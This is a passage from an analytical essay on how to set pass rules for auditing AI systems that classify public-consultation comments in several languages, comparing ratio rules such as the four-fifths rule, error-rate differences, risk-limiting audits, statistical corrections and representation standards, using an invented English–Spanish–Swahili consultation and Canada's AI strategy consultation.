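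English is a convenient baseline because developers know most about it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction are especially concentrated in English. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, notes that the human feedback used in training comes mostly from English-speaking annotators. Schlaepfer (2026) argues in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* that commercial competition adds to this imbalance, because companies concentrate on a few leading models and optimise them for languages with plenty of text. English error rates therefore usually reflect how a system performs in the language its developers have worked on most.

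A relative rule requires equal treatment across languages. Bhatia and Vashistha (2026), in *Can the bot really 'speak your language'?*, call for chatbots in India to give people an equal experience whatever language they speak. But a relative rule doesn't limit the error rate itself. A system that misreads 30% of comments in every language satisfies the rule, while one that misreads 0.1% in English and 0.3% in Swahili may break it.

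### Differences and ratios

"Nearly as well as English" can mean a difference in error rates, a ratio of accuracies or a ratio of error rates. In the invented consultation, where the system misreads 5% of English comments, they come out as follows:

| | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 6% | 9% |
| Difference from English | 1 point | 4 points |
| Accuracy divided by English accuracy | 0.99 | 0.96 |
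| Error rate divided by English error rate | 1.2 | 1.8 |

If the auditor requires accuracy of at least four-fifths of the English level, a figure borrowed from US employment guidelines, Spanish and Swahili both pass easily. If the auditor instead allows an error rate of at most 1.25 times the English one (1 divided by 0.8), the same system, tested on the same data, still passes in Spanish but fails in Swahili.

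Each ratio rule is equivalent to a difference rule whose margin depends on the English error rate, e. The accuracy rule allows a gap of 0.2 × (1 − e), and the error rule allows a gap of 0.25 × e. When e is 5%, these gaps are 19 and 1.25 percentage points. The next table gives the highest error rate each rule allows in another language.

| English error rate | Difference of 5 points | Accuracy ratio of 0.8 | Error ratio of 1.25 |
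|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.5% | 20.4% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 10% | 24% | 6.25% |
| 20% | 25% | 36% | 25% |

The accuracy rule would let the system misread 240 of the 1,000 Swahili comments, nearly five times the English rate. The rule is weakest for systems that are highly accurate in English, because four-fifths of a high accuracy still allows several times the English error rate.

Choosing between the difference in error rates and their ratio is harder. If the error rate is 9% in Swahili and 5% in English, the system misreads 4 more of every 100 Swahili speakers than it would if it read Swahili as well as English, and the ratio is 1.8. Error rates of 0.9% and 0.5% have the same ratio, but the excess is only 4 people in 1,000. For a consultation, the difference seems the better basis for a verdict, since the damage depends on how many comments the system misreads. The ratio is more useful as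 a warning that developers have been fixing problems in English and leaving them in Swahili.

### The four-fifths rule in employment law

The four-fifths figure comes from hiring, where it had nothing to do with accuracy. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination in the United States, many employers still used tests that rejected some racial groups more often than others, even if unintentionally. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) describes how federal agencies issued differing guidelines before agreeing on a common set in 1978. Proving that a test predicts job performance is technical and expensive, so the agencies needed a quick way to decide which employers should have to prove this.

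The US agencies behind the four-fifths rule chose to compare selection rates, the share of each group's applicants that the employer hires. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines* include an example in which an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by the highest gives 85%, 80% and 75%. Only the 75% is below four-fifths, so the agencies would normally take it as evidence of "adverse impact", and the employer would then have to justify the test.

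A low ratio led to further questions but did not prove discrimination, and a high ratio did not rule it out. The EEOC denied that the rule tolerates up to 20% discrimination. Courts have mostly refused to treat the ratio as decisive and pay more attention to whether a difference could be due to chance. An auditor who passes every language above 0.8 is using the ratio to end investigations, though it was meant to prompt them.

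The agencies also knew that the ratio works badly when selection rates are high. In their hypothetical example, an employer rejects everyone with an arrest record, which excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, well above four-fifths. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies would have counted this as adverse impact. Similarly, accuracies of 91% in Swahili and 95% in English have a ratio of 0.96, but the error rate in Swahili is 1.8 times the rate in English.

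Raghavan and Kim show the opposite problem at low rates. An employer who hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the rule with a gap of half a percentage point, while one who hires 90% and 73% passes with a gap of 17 points.

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how researchers moved the rule from employment law into software for checking the fairness of AI systems. It points out that using the unfavourable outcome instead of the favourable one changes the ratio. In hiring, the favourable outcome is at least obvious, but an auditor of comment labels could equally justify taking the ratio of accuracies or of error rates. In the invented consultation, that choice decides whether Swahili passes.

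Selection rates also ignore whether each decision was correct. Their closest equivalent in the consultation is the share of comments that the system labels "for". True support is 48% among English speakers and 70% among Swahili speakers, so even a system that labelled every comment correctly would produce a ratio of 0.69 and fail the four-fifths rule. The system should not close that gap, because it reflects a real difference in opinion.

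The rule may soon lose its official standing as well. In October 2026 the EEOC asked the White House to review a final rule that would rescind the interpretive parts of the agency's guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The text was not yet public, but those parts probably include the guidance on adverse impact. The statute would stay the same.

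### Scores as a percentage of English

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists its models' accuracy in 14 other languages on Global-MMLU, a multilingual set of multiple-choice exam questions, as a percentage of the same model's accuracy in English. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba, and Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 94.0% and 87.0%. All four figures would pass a four-fifths rule. Anthropic does not set a minimum on the page, but it advises customers to test the languages they need.

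The page omits the English scores, so readers cannot work out the error ratios. If Fable answered 90% of the English questions correctly, a Swahili score at 99.2% of that level would mean an error rate of 10.7% in Swahili against 10% in English, a ratio of 1.07. If it answered 98% correctly, the error rates would be 2.8% and 2%, a ratio of 1.39. With a limit of 1.25, Fable could therefore pass or fail given the published figure.

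Each score also excludes up to 1.7% of the questions, because safety filters blocked them or the model left them unanswered. That is about twice Fable's shortfall in Swahili. If the excluded questions differ between languages, the exclusions could explain or hide some of the gap.

Schlaepfer reports that researchers have suggested requiring developers to document which languages their products cover. Printing the English score beside the percentages would take little work. An auditor still couldn't use it to judge how well a model interprets opinions, because a model can correctly answer an exam question in Swahili and misinterpret a polite refusal.

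### Making English worse

A system can satisfy a relative rule by treating the better-off group worse, which philosophers call levelling down. Swahili fails the 1.25 limit because its error rate is 9%, compared with 5% for English. If the organisation switched English comments to a cheaper model with a 7.2% error rate, the ratio would fall to 1.25 and Swahili would pass. The system would then misread 154 more English speakers without helping any Swahili speakers.

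Developers can do this unintentionally. Raghavan and Kim describe how developers of hiring software often test a model for differences between groups, remove the data that contributes to those differences, and rebuild the model until it passes. A developer who chose among language models this way could end up with one that misreads 20% of English and 24% of Swahili comments, because its ratio is 1.2. Conversely, if a new version cut English errors from 5% to 3% and changed nothing else, Spanish would go from a pass to a fail.

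Defenders of the relative rule can reasonably reply that a consultation puts all the comments into the same count. Suppose a misreading is as likely to turn a supporter into an opponent as the reverse. A comment then adds on average 1 − 2e of its proper weight to the balance between the two sides, where e is the error rate. English comments keep 90% of their weight and Swahili comments 82%. If the error rate were the same in every language, all the comments would lose the same share and the side with the true majority would still be ahead on average, which unequal error rates do not guarantee.

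That reason for caring about the gap does not justify closing it by misreading more people. Adding an absolute limit, such as no more than 10% errors in any language, including English, would reject the system with 20% and 24% errors. It would not stop the switch to the cheaper English model, since 7.2% and 9% are both below 10%. To prevent that as well, the auditor can fix the English figure at the lowest error rate the organisation has already achieved. Swahili's 9% would then be compared with 5%, whichever model the organisation used for English.

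### When English errors are rare

Error ratios become unstable as the English error rate approaches zero. If the system misread 2 of 400 English comments and 4 of 400 Swahili ones, the ratio would be 2 and Swahili would fail. If it misread only 1 English comment, the ratio would be 4, and if it misread none, the ratio would be undefined.

The EEOC dealt with a similar difficulty in hiring. If an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the Black selection rate is 0.75 times the white rate. But hiring one more Black applicant instead of a white one would make the Black rate the higher one, so the agencies would not normally act on these numbers alone.

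Even the ordinary figures in the invented consultation are less certain than they look. Treating the comments as separate samples gives a 90% interval of 0.74 to 1.95 for the Spanish ratio and about 1.2 to 2.8 for the Swahili ratio. Both intervals include 1.25, so Spanish "passes" only if the auditor ignores sampling error.

Proving that a ratio is below 1.25 takes a very large test. If the true error rate is 5% in both languages, the auditor needs about 4,700 comments in each for an 80% chance of success, compared with 235 to prove that the rates differ by less than 5 points. If the English rate is 5% and the true ratio for Spanish is 1.2, the auditor needs about 129,000 in each. More accurate systems also need larger tests to show that they treat two languages alike by this measure. If both error rates are 1%, the number is about 25,000 instead of 4,700.

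One solution is to accept a language if its error rate is either at most 1.25 times the English rate or at most 1 percentage point above it. The 1-point limit is more lenient when the English rate is below 4%, and the ratio is more lenient above that. This avoids absurd results when the English rate is near zero, but it requires someone to justify a second number.

### Assumptions built into English

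A comparison with English can also carry English assumptions into the test. Bhatia and Vashistha give the example of MMLU, the English exam questions on which Global-MMLU builds. The Bengali translation still includes questions about the First Amendment to the US constitution, although Article 19 of India's constitution would be more relevant to many Bengali speakers, so a low score may reflect ignorance of America as much as weakness in Bengali.

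This problem also affects tests of how a system reads opinions, especially if the system sorts comments by reason. Suppose the designers of a consultation on a dam read the English comments first and chose cost, noise and wildlife as the categories. A Swahili speaker objects because the water would cover family graves. If both the system and the people who set the reference labels file this under "cost", the test records a correct answer. If the labellers are unsure and choose a different category from the system, the error rate for Swahili goes up because the categories were based on English comments.

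*Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* found that models writing in French and Chinese tended to use English-influenced patterns. An auditor who scores French summaries by their closeness to English ones could reward this tendency.

Models do not always behave best in English. In Kumar's audit of stereotypes, all ten models leaned towards the stereotyped sentence more strongly in English than in any of the other seven languages. On average, they preferred it on 63% of English items and 51% of Swahili items. A rule that rewarded closeness to English would have favoured languages in which the models leaned more strongly towards stereotypes. The lower Swahili average did not prove that the models were fairer in Swahili, because the comparison measured only consistency with English.

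An auditor can measure performance against English without making English the standard of correctness. Designers can draw categories from comments in every language, and Swahili speakers can decide what a Swahili comment means. The only thing the auditor then takes from English is its error rate, as a sign of how well the system can read.

It also matters which country the English baseline is for. *JuICE* (2026) had three models write stories, ideas and advice for people in four countries, in English and in each country's main language. Native speakers then marked the cultural and linguistic errors and checked other possible errors that two more models suggested. The counts below are for 150 responses in each language.

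| Language of the responses | Errors | Ratio to English for the US | Ratio to English for the same country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1,107 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Indonesian | 1,237 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Bengali | 1,734 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Under a limit of 1.25, Korean fails against English written for Americans but passes against English written for Koreans. Much of its apparent disadvantage comes from the models knowing less about Korean life, which causes errors in English too. The ratios are rough because each country had its own annotators, and some groups may have been stricter. They also measure errors in writing rather than in reading comments. But an auditor of Swahili could use the same design, with English comments from Kenya or Tanzania as the comparator, which would come closer to isolating the effect of language.

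### Other comparators

The original four-fifths rule (EEOC, 2024) compares each group with whichever group has the highest selection rate. Watkins and colleagues point out that the version used in AI research compares each group with the majority instead, which is the same thing only if the majority is the most favoured group. Comparing every language with the best-served one would follow the original rule. In the invented consultation, and in every column of Anthropic's table, the best-served language is English anyway. With many languages, though, the lowest measured error rate is partly luck. If a system had a true error rate of 5% in 70 languages and the auditor tested 400 comments in each, the language with the fewest errors would probably show only about 10, and a typical language with 20 would look twice as bad.

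An average is steadier but depends on which languages it includes. The consultation's average error rate is 5.6% when weighted by number of comments, and Swahili's rate is 1.6 times that. If each language counts equally, the average is 6.7% and the ratio is 1.35. Swahili exceeds the 1.25 limit either way. But if the government added three languages with error rates of 15%, the equal-weight average would rise to 10.8% and Swahili would pass comfortably. Higher error rates in other languages should not make Swahili's acceptable.

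The auditor can instead judge the system only by its error rate in its worst language, here Swahili at 9%. Making English worse then doesn't improve the score, but reading Swahili better does. This rule ignores inequality between languages when every error rate is low, which seems right if the remaining errors are too few to matter. It doesn't set an acceptable error rate for the worst language, so the auditor has to base that on something else, such as the performance of human translators or the harm to the result. The auditor also has to count a dropped language as a failure, because the quickest way to improve the worst score is to stop accepting comments in that language.

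## Limits on harm to the aggregate result

In the hypothetical consultation, the government will read that 51% of comments support the proposal, but hardly anyone will read the 10,000 labels behind that figure. An auditor can therefore base the limit on the result, tolerating misreadings up to the point where they could change what the government reports or decides.

In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) similarly advise social scientists to set a target for agreement with human labels before they start, and to derive it from what the labels are for, such as comparing two groups. Deriving a limit this way is hard because an auditor has to know how misreadings change the aggregate result. In the guide's own running example, which rates how specific students' study goals are, the expected level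 comes from the agreement among four human annotators, not from any later analysis.

### How misreadings move a total

Let p be the true share of supporters. Sensitivity is the share of supporters whom the system labels "for", and specificity is the share of opponents whom it labels "against". The reported share q then consists of the supporters whom the system recognises and the opponents whom it mistakes for supporters:

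q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. Subtracting p from both sides gives the shift in the result:

q − p = (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) − p × (1 − sensitivity)

The first term counts opponents recorded as supporters, and the second counts supporters recorded as opponents. The error rate is the sum of the two, but errors in opposite directions cancel, so the result shifts only by the difference, which is the one-way error.

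At the rates in the invented consultation, the system misreads about 560 of the 10,000 comments. If it counts 280 supporters as opponents and 280 opponents as supporters, it still reports the correct total of 5,100 supporters. But if it misreads only 100 comments, all from supporters, it reports 5,000 supporters, which is not a majority.

Errors may not cancel out even when the system misreads both sides at the same rate. Suppose there are 700 Swahili supporters and 300 Swahili opponents, and the system misreads 9% of each group. It counts 63 supporters as opponents and 27 opponents as supporters, so reported support falls from 70% to 66.4%. Equal error rates move the reported share towards 50%, and move it further when opinion is more lopsided, so a community that largely agrees will look more divided than it is.

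### The limit in the invented consultation

Support is 100 comments above half. If the true error rate is 9%, the system misreads about 90 Swahili comments, and these errors alone cannot change the result. Even if every error turned a supporter into an opponent, 5,010 supporters would remain. But the test covered only 400 comments, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is 11.4%. That allows 114 misread comments, which is more than the margin, so an auditor who knows only the total error rate cannot pass Swahili.

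The direction of the errors may decide whether Swahili passes. Suppose that 280 of the 400 test comments support the proposal, the same share as in the consultation, and that 30 of the 36 errors turn support into opposition while 6 do the reverse. The net loss of support is 24 in 400, or 6%, which is 60 comments in the consultation. Its standard error, from the formula used earlier for parallel comments, is about 1.5 points. The upper bound is then 8.4%, or about 84 comments, so Swahili passes.

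That calculation works only because the test has the same mix of opinion as the consultation. If the auditor had tested 200 supporters and 200 opponents and found the same 30 and 6 errors, the system would be misreading 15% of supporters and 3% of opponents. In a consultation with 700 supporters and 300 opponents, those rates would produce a net loss of 96 comments instead of 60. A parallel test set has the same mix in every language, so that mix will seldom match the consultation's. The auditor can avoid the problem by drawing the test comments at random from the consultation.

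Errors in English threaten the result much more. A net one-way error of 1.5% moves 105 of the 7,000 English comments and removes the majority. In the test, that would correspond to 13 of the 20 English errors going one way and 7 the other. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four. Even a split of 10 and 10 would leave an upper bound of 1.8% on the net error, or about 129 comments. With 400 test comments, English can pass only if its errors lean slightly towards support. English was the standard in the relative rules, but it is the hardest language to pass here because most people wrote in it.

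| Language | Comments | Net one-way error that removes the majority |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7,000 | 1.4% |
| Spanish | 2,000 | 5% |
| Swahili | 1,000 | 10% |
| Any language with 100 comments | 100 | 100% |

Shifts in different languages also add up. If the system loses 60 Swahili supporters and 50 Spanish ones, each language stays within its own limit, but the combined loss of 110 removes the majority. The auditor therefore has to bound the combined shift. Suppose the English and Spanish errors split evenly in the tests, which leaves the estimated loss at 60. The upper bound on the combined loss is still about 197 comments, with most of the remaining uncertainty coming from English. To bring that bound below 100, people would have to read roughly 4,800 comments drawn from the consultation, nearly half of the total.

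A result this close leaves little room for error in any language. If 60% of commenters had supported the proposal, the lead over half would have been 1,000 comments, and every limit in the table would have been ten times higher, capped at 100%.

### Audits of election results

Election officials also need to know whether counting errors could have changed an outcome. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explains a statistical procedure for testing this. Auditors examine randomly chosen paper ballots by hand. They stop when the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won, and otherwise continue until they have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops early when the reported outcome is wrong. With a risk limit of 10%, a wrong outcome has at least a 90% chance of leading to a full hand count.

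The work required depends mainly on how close the result was. In the simplest version, which looks only at the sampled ballots, Lindeman and Stark expect an audit to examine 120 ballots if the winner has 60% of the vote, 480 at 55% and 3,860 at 52%. Barack Obama won California in 2008 with 61.1% of 13.7 million ballots, and about 97 ballots would have been enough to confirm his win. At 51%, the same method would need more than 11,000 draws, which is more than the number of comments in the invented consultation.

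A more efficient version compares the machine's reading of each sampled ballot with a person's. It treats the two directions of error differently. An overstatement is an error that made the winner's lead look too big, and an understatement made it look too small. In a count with only two labels, every misreading changes the lead by two votes. Let o be the number of overstatements in the sample, u the number of understatements and m the lead over the loser divided by the number of ballots. For a risk limit of 10%, the rule in Lindeman and Stark then lets the audit stop after n ballots if:

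n ≥ (4.8 + 7o − 6.16u) / m

In the consultation, support leads by 5,100 to 4,900, so m is 2%. If the first 240 comments contain no errors, the audit can stop. Each comment wrongly counted as support raises the required number of comments by 350, and each one wrongly counted as opposition lowers it by 308. Errors in opposite directions don't fully cancel, because a sample with many errors is weaker evidence than one with none.

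At the system's error rate of 5.6%, this audit would be very unlikely to stop early. If the errors split evenly, every 100 comments people check add about 118 to the number required, so the required number grows faster than the number checked. With an error rate of only 1%, also split evenly, the audit would need about 300 comments. Lindeman and Stark had voting machines in mind, and a properly working machine should almost never give one candidate's vote to another. An AI system that is quite good by the standards of text labelling is far too inaccurate for their simple rule when the result is close.

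A full hand count is also less conclusive in a consultation than in an election. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that the hand count is generally the legal touchstone, so by definition it shows the true outcome. In a consultation with one translator per comment, the translators would misread about 410 of the 10,000 comments, which could itself change the majority. The consultation would need several readers for each comment, or at least for the ones readers find difficult.

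Election audits avoid a problem with equivalence margins because officials can set the risk limit before anyone sees a result, even though the amount of checking depends on that result. An auditor of an AI system could likewise announce beforehand that the audit will have at most a 10% chance of confirming a false majority. Under that same limit, a 20-point lead would need little human reading and a 2-point lead would need a lot. When the evidence is weak, the procedure requires people to read more comments and keeps every language in the count.

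### Label errors and comparisons between groups

Consultation reports usually compare groups as well as giving the overall majority, and those comparisons can be wrong even if the total is right. In the invented consultation, 52% of Spanish speakers and 48% of English speakers support the proposal. That difference would disappear if one-way errors lowered the measured support among Spanish speakers by 2 points and raised it among English speakers by 2 points.

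Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often label errors change comparisons of this kind. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if using the model's labels instead of the human labels changed whether the difference was statistically significant, or changed its direction.

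By this measure, the models led to wrong conclusions in 31% to 50% of cases. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. In 4% to 16% of the cases with a real difference, the labels produced a significant difference in the opposite direction.

Accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, a model reached 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still produced wrong conclusions half the time. For several models and tasks, the conclusions were worse than those from randomly placed errors at the same accuracy, which suggests that the models' errors were partly biased in one direction. High agreement among the human labellers did not predict safer conclusions, and passing the Alternative Annotator Test, which compares a model with individual people, did not guarantee them.

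The 31% figure should not serve as an estimate for current systems, because the best models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The measure is also strict. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the study counts these as opposite conclusions, although the p-values barely differ. Error rates approached 70% near p = 0.05 but stayed substantial far from it, so borderline cases explain only part of the problem. The result is good evidence against assuming that a 90% accuracy threshold protects every comparison in a report, but weaker evidence about simple majorities, which the study did not test.

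Baumann and colleagues also found that a researcher who deliberately chose among the tested models and a handful of prompts could have produced a significant difference in 94% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and could have reversed 68% of the real differences. An organisation that tries several systems and picks one after seeing the totals has the same freedom. The auditor should require the organisation to name the model and the instructions before it processes the comments.

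### Correcting the total

If the auditor knows the system's sensitivity and specificity, the misclassification formula also works in reverse:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the Swahili test with 280 supporters and 120 opponents, the system recognised 250 of the supporters (a sensitivity of 0.893) and 114 of the opponents (a specificity of 0.95). The estimator corrects the reported share of 64% to (0.64 − 0.05) / 0.843, or 70%, which is the true share.

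*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a related correction to real data. A model had labelled 3,850 segments from British police logs for signs that someone involved was vulnerable, and people reviewed 250 of the segments. The researchers repeatedly drew samples from the reviewed segments, estimated how often each of the model's labels should have been a different one, and relabelled the whole collection accordingly. The model had been over-sensitive, so the estimates fell for every type of vulnerability. The intervals remained wide, especially for the rarer types.

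The threshold still matters when the auditor can correct a poor system's totals, because the accuracy of the correction depends on the human sample. If English errors are evenly split, 400 test comments leave the corrected English total uncertain by about 140 comments either way. That is more than the majority's lead, so the correction removes the expected bias but cannot confirm the result.

Each language also needs its own sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the use of a judge's measured errors on one model's answers to correct its scores for another model. On a set of biology questions, the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, and the shared correction produced a confident estimate that ranked the two models' accuracy in the wrong order.

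The same thing can happen between languages. If the system misreads 5% of supporters and 5% of opponents among English speakers, it reports 48.2% support. Correcting that figure with the Swahili error rates gives 51.3%, so English speakers appear to support a proposal that most of them oppose. Measuring error rates separately for every language is expensive, and evaluators will be most tempted to borrow them for languages with few qualified readers.

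The comments in the sample must also resemble the rest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), which estimates how much harmful material people see online, warns that error rates from a convenience sample will mislead if the most widely seen content is also the hardest to label. It recommends drawing the check sample with the same random procedure as the main sample. In a consultation, a sample with too many easy comments would make the correction too small.

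The method fails almost entirely for rare opinions. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police reports of car crashes for mentions of pregnancy, which appear in perhaps one report in a thousand. At that frequency, even a very small false-alarm rate produces more false cases than true ones, and the corrected count becomes meaningless. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 Swahili commenters object because the water would cover family graves. A system that wrongly assigns this reason to 1% of the other comments adds about 10 false cases. To correct the total, the auditor would need a very precise estimate of that error rate.

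Baumann and colleagues compared correcting a model's labels with using human labels alone. Two correction methods cut false findings to roughly the intended level, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than uncorrected labels did. On average, 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that included a model's labels.

That advice probably does not apply to a consultation with an accurate system. A random sample of 1,000 human labels estimates overall support to within about 2.6 percentage points. The auditor can instead take the system's total for all 10,000 comments and adjust it by the average gap between human and system labels in the sample, a simple form of a method that Fiedler favours. If the system misreads 5.6% of comments, the adjusted estimate is accurate to within about 1.2 points. This is clearly better, although neither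 estimate can confirm that support is 1 point above half.

Correcting a published result could also overturn a correct one. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* says that changing an election outcome on statistical grounds alone is unwise for this reason, and generally illegal. No such law applies to a consultation, but the organisation could guard against the error by publishing the raw and corrected totals side by side and having people read more comments if the two show different majorities. Correcting the totals also leaves the individual labels unchanged. The Swahili speakers whom the system recorded as opponents are still listed as opponents in the files, so a summary written from those files will still misdescribe them.

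### Groups too small to change the total

The main objection to limits based on the result is that they protect people only in proportion to their numbers. In the invented consultation, the system could misread all 90 comments in one language without endangering the majority. With overall support at 60%, it could record all 700 Swahili supporters as opponents and still pass.

Even the Swahili result that passed was seriously distorted. The net loss of 60 comments preserved the majority but lowered reported support among Swahili speakers from 70% to 64%. A report based on this result could not say that more than two-thirds of Swahili speakers support the proposal, although they do.

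The auditor can partly address this by setting a limit for each figure the report will contain. If the government publishes support by language, the Swahili figure needs its own limit. But someone then has to decide how many points of error to allow in that figure, which again means choosing an equivalence margin. If no decision depends on the figure, there is no result to work backwards from.

Limits are even harder to set for summaries, because a view held by few people can disappear without changing any number. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gathered 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten public questions and had language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote down their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers trained a small model on those ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language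 models. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions.

The scoring model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's, although the best general-purpose model reached about 0.20. A correlation of 0.48 is high enough to detect a tendency across many summaries but too low to judge whether a single summary was fair. All the participants lived in one country, so the study also cannot separate the effect of holding a minority view from the effect of writing in a minority language. Speakers in the European Parliament study did use different languages, but weaknesses in the similarity measure obscured the comparison.

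### The audit of Canada's AI consultation

An overall success rate could hide such losses in Canada's consultation on its AI strategy. In October 2025 the industry department, ISED, collected more than 64,600 answers from over 11,300 respondents. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), four language models helped to identify themes and human reviewers checked and refined the analysis, which the department describes as "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time". BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* reports that the department wanted at least 90% success in sorting answers into categories but did not explain how it determined success.

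In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) compared the published summaries with the original answers on two of the eight topics, education and public trust. Each summary had six sentences. A program turned every answer and summary sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and each participant's coverage score was the similarity between their answer and the closest summary sentence. As a baseline, Mahajan replaced the summary with the answers of six randomly drawn participants and repeated this 2,000 times.

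Both official summaries did worse than the random draws. Average coverage for education was 0.514, about 9% below the 0.565 for random participants. For trust it was 0.533, about 8% below their 0.579. Some of the gap may come from style, because one person's answer tends to sound more like another's than like government prose. Mahajan acknowledges that a random draw would also make a poor report, so the comparison is only a warning sign.

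Mahajan counted participants as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average. By this rule, the summaries excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. These overall rates are almost useless for judging the summaries, because about 16% of values in a bell-shaped distribution lie below that line however good or bad the summary is. Moving the line to half a standard deviation below the average raises the education figure to 31.8%, and moving it to two standard deviations lowers it to 1.6%. If every participant's coverage rose by the same amount, the exclusion rate would not change.

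The differences between groups are more informative, because the groups kept the same order whichever cutoff Mahajan used. A clustering program had sorted the answers by meaning. The rule excluded 88.1% of the 193 people in a cluster labelled "Distrust in technology and oversight" and 78.6% of the 173 who criticised educational technology, but none of the 335 who wrote about workforce skills. Each of the two critical clusters made up about 7% of the answers on its topic, so a system could have misfiled every answer in one of them and still met a 90% success target.

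Mahajan concludes that exclusion concentrates among dissenters, which is broadly right, but some clusters don't fit it. Only 0.7% of a cluster sceptical about AI in education fell below the line, while 50.2% of a cluster labelled "Trust through Transparency and Regulation" did. The labels are rough, since GPT-4o-mini chose most of them after reading ten answers per cluster.

A low score does not prove exclusion either. The official summary on trust reports that many respondents "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI" and demanded strict regulation. A distrustful respondent might accept this as a fair, if brief, account. Mahajan points out that the score cannot distinguish a lost view from one the summary has faithfully generalised. Auditors could use the scores to choose which answers people should compare with the summary, but setting a pass threshold on them would be a mistake.

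For cross-lingual fidelity, the audit's biggest gap is that Mahajan removed the answers written mainly in French, 71 on education and 83 on trust, so the audit cannot show whether the process treated Canada's two official languages alike. Comparing the French answers with the English summary would run into the same problem with similarity scores as the European Parliament study. But the department also published its report in French, so an auditor could compare the French answers with the French text and ask bilingual readers to check a sample of the low scores.

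### A limit based on the size of a group

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to work backwards from a group instead of a total. It uses justified representation, a standard from voting theory, to audit how organisers of public deliberations choose a few questions to put to experts. If n people take part and k questions can be asked, any group of at least n/k people with similar preferences should have at least one question that represents them.

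The same standard applies to summaries. If a report on the 10,000 comments has room for 20 points, a view shared by 500 people warrants one of them. Suppose 520 Swahili speakers want the government to move the family graves before it builds anything. If the system misreads 9% of their comments, only 473 remain, too few to warrant a point, even though the majority for or against the proposal may not change. The system must therefore misread no more than 20 of this group's comments, or 3.8%.

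De and colleagues found that questions chosen or written by algorithms were generally more representative than those human moderators chose. Randomly chosen questions failed the standard in all 12 deliberations used to compare similarity programs, so doing better than a random draw is a low bar. Like Mahajan's audit, theirs infers what people want from the similarity between texts, so it has the same weakness across languages.

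The standard can still leave small groups out. It entitles a view shared by 200 people to a place only if the report has room for at least 50 points. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) describes another weakness. If organisers select seven opinions, two very popular ones may satisfy the rule, which then places no requirement on the other five.

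## One pass rule for many languages

The table below shows the verdict on the invented consultation under each of the four grounds. The last row covers each language separately, assuming that the English and Spanish errors split evenly between the two sides.

| Ground | Rule | English | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence margin | less than 5 points worse than English | baseline | pass | inconclusive |
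| Human translators | no more errors than a single translator | fail | fail | pass |
| Error relative to English | at most 1.25 times the English error rate | baseline | pass | fail |
| Harm to the aggregate result | one-way error too small to remove the majority | inconclusive | pass | pass |

Only Spanish comes close to passing everywhere. Swahili, with 36 errors, passes, fails or gets an inconclusive result depending on the rule.

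The verdicts conflict partly because they use different standards of proof. The translator and ratio verdicts ignore sampling error, while the other two allow for it. If the auditor allowed for it throughout, every verdict in the translator and ratio rows would become inconclusive, because 400 comments are too few to distinguish 9% from 10% or a ratio of 1.8 from 1.25. A combined rule should therefore use one standard of proof. The verdicts would still conflict in a very large test with the same percentages, because Swahili would fail only the ratio, and English and Spanish would fail only the comparison with translators.

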